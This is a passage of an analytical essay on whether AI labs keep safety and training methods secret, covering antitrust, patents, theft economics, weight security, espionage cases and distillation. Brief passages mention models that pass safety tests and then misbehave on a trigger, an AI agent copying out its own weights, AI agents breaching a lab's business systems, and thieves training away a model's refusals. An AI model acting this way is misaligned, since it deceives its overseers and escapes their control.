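Antitrust law is a poor excuse for keeping a safety method secret, because a lab can publish a paper without making an agreement with anyone. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak should usually be legally safe too. An agreement to delay new models carries much more antitrust risk, because it limits what customers can buy.

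Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law prevents useful cooperation. Company lawyers need time to review each exchange, and in late 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The article quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese labs, though they had discussed how to identify it.

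That testimony is specific, but companies that don't want to cooperate have an interest in blaming the law, and the people who wrote the article helped develop a bill to change it. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk may deter joint safety testing, though OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models a few months earlier. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks current law gives labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

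Just Security supports the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. senators from both parties introduced in July. It would exempt companies that exchange information or help each other in good faith to reduce certain AI security risks, including loss of human control. They could also agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. A company using the exemption would have to prove that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. The exemption would probably protect sharing a monitoring technique, but sharing a method like RLHF, which also improves the product, would be harder to defend.

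On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

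The Sherman Act lawsuit over the AI slowdown pact concerns the pace of development. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Even a complete victory for them would not make it illegal to publish or share a safety method. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the case could still make company lawyers more cautious, especially since the complaint relies on the executives' public statements.

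An antitrust exemption has little support from the government. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. The Trump administration thinks the companies want protection from competition, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, but many wanted official guidance. One said the industry is tempted to set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as other industries have done.

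Antitrust guidance would be a sensible first step for sharing methods, and it has a good precedent. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. But guidance would not prevent private lawsuits like the one over the slowdown, and in 2015 Congress added a statutory exemption for cybersecurity. Neither guidance nor an exemption would make a lab share a method it preferred to keep secret for commercial reasons.

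### Patents and free licenses

It is unclear how many safety methods the labs have patented. They would be difficult to count, because a patent on training or filtering need not mention safety, and the newest applications are not yet public. A method described in a published paper could still be covered by a patent, since the inventor may have applied for one before publishing, and American law allows a year to apply afterward.

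Labs probably have little reason to patent most safety methods. These patents would be as hard to enforce as patents on other training methods, and a lab that wants everyone to use a method can publish it to keep others from patenting it.

Sandhaus and colleagues mention Volvo's patent for the modern seat belt, the best-known case of a company giving away a safety patent. Any carmaker could see how the belt worked, so the patent was the main legal obstacle to copying it. A free license would do much less for a secret training method, because competitors can't use a method they haven't seen. If a lab patented and published a method, a free license would remove the risk of a lawsuit, provided its terms were clearer than those of OpenAI's patent pledge, but it would not supply the training data or the know-how.

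License terms can matter more for software. Meta let most companies use its safety filter, Llama Guard, for free, but the license required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. This would have included Google, which released its own family of safety filters, ShieldGemma, in July 2024.

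## Theft, espionage and the value of a secret

If a lab publishes a method and lets everyone use it, no one needs to steal it. A secret method is valuable because rivals don't have it, which gives some of them a reason to steal it. The lab then has to pay to guard the method, and some ways of guarding it can make the lab's own safety work harder.

### Why a secret attracts thieves

Stealing a method is worthwhile on average if pV is greater than c, where p is the chance of success, V is the method's value to whoever receives it, and c combines the expense of the attempt with its risks, including prison. Publishing the method cuts V to zero. Better security lowers p and raises c but doesn't reduce V, which grows as the lab's lead grows.

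Suppose a rival plans to spend $1 billion on computing for its next model. The data-ordering trick saves a tenth of the compute, so it would be worth about $100 million to the rival, and even a one-in-ten chance of getting it would be worth $10 million. Stealing many tricks at once is worth much more. If the lab has 20 such tricks and the savings multiply, a rival that knew none of them could cut its compute to 12% of the original amount (0.9^20). At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain each year, that much progress would take the whole field about 14 months.

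The rival probably gains less, because it will already have found some of the tricks itself, and others may not work with its own data and software.

Publishing is a poor way to protect a lab's best methods from theft, because the lab is certain to lose an advantage that a thief might never have taken. Publishing makes more sense for methods that give only a small edge, since the lab no longer has to guard them and can better protect its important secrets.

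AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that labs left to themselves will spend too little on security. Completely isolated networks slow research and put off recruits who are used to Silicon Valley's openness. Fixing flaws in shared open-source software helps every competitor equally, so each lab would rather someone else did it. Good security takes a long time to build, so a lab that waits for a breach before investing may be too late. A lab also bears only part of the harm if a thief uses its model dangerously.

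### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Most public work on AI security concerns model weights, which are easier to guard than methods because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. A lab can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was doing this. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than nine days, giving the lab more time to notice.

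A two-page description of a training method is about six kilobytes of text. It would cross the same connection in half a millisecond, and an employee could remember it.

| | Weights | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About a terabyte for a trillion parameters | A page, a few thousand pages or a memory |
| Who needs access | The computers that run the model, and a few engineers | Most of the researchers who work on training |
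| What a thief gets | A finished model to run and adapt | Help with building other models, given enough chips and skilled staff |
| How long it stays useful | Until better models overtake it | Months for a small trick, possibly years for a basic design |
| Signs of theft | An unusually large transfer, or the model turning up elsewhere | Often none |

Wide access to methods is probably a bigger security problem than their small size. Employees can use a model without access to its weights, but researchers can't improve a training method without knowing what it is. Methods also appear in meeting notes, slides and chat messages, so a lab has many more places to guard.

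In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models, according to AI Frontiers. The New York Times reported the following year that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach but not the public.

Stolen methods are harder to use than stolen weights. A thief who has the weights and enough chips can run the model right away. Using a stolen training method still requires data, far more computing power and much of the tacit knowledge that is never written down.

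### RAND's security levels

In May 2024 the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels. Each is meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before:

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop | Resources RAND had in mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
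| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking group on an ordinary operation | A hundred people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

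A one-in-ten chance of getting the data-ordering trick might justify spending $10 million, which is an SL4 budget. A state or a very rich company may therefore find even a modest secret worth more effort than SL3 security could withstand.

Labs have claimed much less than SL5. Google stated in its Gemini 2.5 model card, which AI Frontiers quotes, that the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". In May 2025, Anthropic adopted its stricter security standard for its most capable model at the time. The standard was meant to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programs that target Anthropic specifically. AI Frontiers judged that nobody outside the companies could say exactly which level each had reached.

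Labs have a good reason not to list their defenses, because the list would help an attacker. That reason doesn't really apply to stating a security level and having an outsider confirm it, since an attacker would learn roughly how hard a theft would be but not how to carry it out.

Governments have also concentrated on weights. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but has no similar requirement for training methods. The European Union's Code of Practice expects signers to protect their most capable models against outside criminals and insiders. This emphasis is sensible, since anyone who steals a dangerous model's weights can run it immediately. But a lab could meet a high standard for protecting its weights and still discuss its best methods on a poorly secured chat system.

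The American government has promised to help by sharing intelligence with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Only a government is likely to know much about another government's spying plans.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

The courts have examined one theft of AI secrets in detail. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. The text of those pages would take up only a few megabytes. They described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

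While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* that a grand jury had indicted him on four counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The two crimes can involve the same documents, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft.

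In closing arguments, Ding's lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China catch up in computing infrastructure. On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

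In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

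On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's October report, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

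That month the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the government accused them of taking part in or supporting a significant theft of trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them. The sanctions law does not require proof that the thief meant to help a foreign government, so the State Department could use it even though the espionage convictions had failed.

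Ding's case shows that one trusted engineer could take much of the documentation for a leading company's AI infrastructure. US prosecutors have not proved that China's government was behind the theft, and the defense disputed that anyone had used the documents. The case did not involve model weights or the data and settings Google uses to train a particular model.

A prison sentence of just under a year seems light given how much such secrets could be worth. It may still deter an individual engineer, who would serve the time while an employer or investor took most of the profit. Sanctions are a reasonable attempt to also penalize the companies that might benefit.

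### A recording device at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room to record private discussions. OpenAI found the device on September 30 and says it used its own AI models to trace where it came from, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company fired Alfozan.

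Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to the only charge against him, intercepting oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or spying for a foreign government.

Prosecutors say Alfozan's personal computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, many including "discussions of what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. Prosecutors replied that he was wrong to presume their investigation was complete.

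A judge held Alfozan without bail in October, after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). On November 24 the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Jury selection is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

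OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That offers limited reassurance about methods, because a conversation between executives could reveal a promising research direction, a failed experiment or the date of the next release without exposing any weights or code.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

The same fall, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered the business systems of another lab, Anthropic, through third-party software in under 12 hours. They said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

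In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion. Anthropic said the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

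The two accounts mostly disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether it was proper. Both are compatible with Anthropic having protected its weights much better than its office software, which is the right priority. But OpenAI lost information about its methods through internal communications in 2023, so an intruder who reaches only a lab's messages may still find something important.

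### Distillation and the law

A company can distill a rival's model by training on answers that any customer can get, so it doesn't need to break into the rival's systems. Labs also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and acting as an agent. Tishler reports that Anthropic counted about 24,000 such accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and, although DeepSeek is the most famous of the three, only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

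For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass much of R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models. The total Anthropic alleges is 20 times that, which would be more than enough to improve a competing model if the answers were good. DeepSeek's alleged share is less than a fifth of the 800,000 and could at most have helped with particular skills.

Anthropic based these figures on its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and it has a commercial interest in portraying its competitors as copycats. But it is in the best position to know who uses its service. OpenAI also made a similar accusation the same month, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect training data. In April, the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models.

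DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of OpenAI's accusation. In material published with its *Nature* paper in September 2025, it said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its data might contain some. This is plausible, because the web by then contained a lot of text from ChatGPT. The explanation doesn't address Anthropic's later charge, which concerns accounts on Claude rather than text DeepSeek collected incidentally from the web.

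Distillation also happens between American labs. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He added that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". Validation means checking a model's answers against another model's, and like distillation, it involves sending many questions and saving the answers. Tishler expects companies accused of distillation to say they were validating their models. The original lab would then have to prove what its competitor had done with the answers, which it can't see from outside.

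The law is unsettled on whether distillation is trade secret theft, and Tishler knows of no published decision that directly addresses the question. A lab's weights and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, but a distiller receives only the answers that the lab sells to the public, and reverse engineering is legal.

The lab would reply that it never put the model itself on sale. On this theory, the secret is everything the model has learned. That cost a great deal to produce, and customers may use it only through a controlled service, so a distiller who extracts much of it has taken what the lab chose not to release. The lab could add that the distiller broke its terms of service, and could cite the *Compulife* ruling on automated copying.

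The reverse engineering argument looks somewhat stronger when the distiller used the model's ordinary answers. The lab's argument is stronger if the distiller used false identities or extracted information that the lab had tried to hide, such as a model's full reasoning text. Breach of contract would be a simpler claim in either case, though an American lab might have trouble collecting damages from a company in China.

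Two of Tishler's hypotheticals show how far the problem could spread. In one, an engineer moves to a competitor and uses knowledge of which questions best draw out the old employer's model. That list of questions could be secret even if the model's answers are not. In the other, a startup builds its product on an open model and later discovers that someone had distilled that model from a closed one. The startup might be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the model contained stolen secrets, but courts have not decided how much it would have to check.

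Tishler calls the finances of distillation compelling, comparing GPT-5's reported development cost of more than $2 billion with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1. This exaggerates the savings because the $6 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research.

Publishing training methods would not prevent distillation, because a distiller can copy a model's abilities without knowing how the lab produced them. Publication might slightly reduce the temptation to distill, because competitors could more easily build the same abilities themselves.

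### How theft could cut into testing

The theft of a method could make the leading model less safe even if the thief never releases anything dangerous. Suppose a lab is four and a half months ahead, about the spread among the ten best models in late 2025. It could spend two extra months on testing and still release first. If a theft cuts its lead to one month, the same testing would let a rival release first, so the lab may decide to test less.

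Some evidence supports part of this argument. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Competition therefore seems able to shorten testing, though the report does not show whether the shorter tests missed anything.

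The other part, that theft adds significantly to the pressure, is still conjecture. No public case shows a lab testing less because someone had stolen its methods. Rivals already catch up legally within months, as they did after o1, so theft would have to happen often or involve very important methods to change the pace much. A state with large data centers but few good methods would gain the most from theft.

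A longer lead also gives a lab time for safety work, but the lab might instead use the extra months to train an even more capable model. Or it might release on the same day as it would have with a shorter lead, and make more money.

### What compartmentalization hides from safety staff

The obvious way to protect a method is to tell fewer people about it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 63% if 1,000 people know the secret (1 − 0.999^1000) and 5% if 50 people do.

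The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "tents" that limited who could discuss a project. While OpenAI was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project's tent before talking about it in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that staff at first had access to either everything or nothing. OpenAI later became better at giving people the information they needed without telling them about other projects. It also tightened its security after DeepSeek released R1 and was accused of distillation.

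Compartmentalization can keep safety staff from seeing what they should check. OpenAI's o1, for example, was trained to reason at length, which raises new safety questions, such as whether its reasoning text accurately reflects what it is doing. A safety researcher without access to the project could not have started on those questions until OpenAI shared the work. There is no public evidence that OpenAI excluded the people responsible for testing o1, or that its secrecy caused anyone to miss a flaw.

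Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, argued in 2025 that a company building extremely powerful AI in secret would leave a small group to find flaws that a much larger community of scientists might have caught. Members of such a group may also share assumptions and feel the same pressure to finish.

Letting more safety staff in probably weakens security only slightly. If five of the 50 people on the project work on safety, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw, together they have a 41% chance of catching it. Adding 25 more safety researchers raises this to 96%, while the yearly chance of a leak rises only from about 5% to 7%. These figures are invented, and researchers who think alike will do worse. But the yearly leak risk would have to be far higher than one in a thousand per person before excluding safety staff was clearly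 worthwhile.

A lab could therefore require every restricted project to include safety staff from the start, and give a few senior safety staff access to all the projects. Those few would be attractive targets for spies, so the lab would have to protect them especially well.

Secrecy can also stop safety staff from asking outsiders for help, and the line between consulting and leaking can be unclear. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for safety and security problems, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He had also warned OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to protect its secrets from foreign governments, though OpenAI said those concerns were not why it fired him.

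### Secrecy as a safety measure

Aschenbrenner became one of the best-known advocates of stronger secrecy. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that failing to protect algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive in the race to build human-level AI. On this view, a careful lab can slow down before a dangerous step only if less careful rivals don't already have its methods.

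The same concern applies to agreements between companies or governments. If several labs agreed to pause, a thief outside the agreement could continue with the labs' best ideas.

Security also protects a model from tampering. As AI Frontiers points out, a saboteur would get into a lab the same way a thief would, but would try to change the model instead of copying it. Researchers have shown that models can pass safety tests and then behave badly when a particular signal appears. A corrupted model could do lasting damage if the lab used it to help train its successors.

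Some of these measures would also help against a model that misbehaves on its own. Limiting how fast data can leave a computer makes it harder to copy the weights out, whether a person or an AI agent is trying. A thief who gets the weights can run the model without the lab's monitoring and train away its refusals, so guarding the weights protects the public as well as the lab's profits.

This makes a convincing case for protecting weights and unreleased models, but a weaker one for training methods, because rivals can rediscover a method but not a set of weights. Keeping a method secret delays rivals, perhaps by a few months for a striking new ability. The safety value of that delay depends on which lab is ahead, since secrecy can also preserve the lead of a lab that is more reckless than its rivals.

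A lab can have strong security and still share some information with the public and the government. AI Frontiers calls for both stricter security and more transparency. Under its proposal, companies would tell the American government about their most capable internal models and how they protect those models, and the government would share intelligence and expertise in return. It also suggests that key staff at some companies might need security clearances. Such a requirement could reduce the number of people able to check the models, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a clearance.
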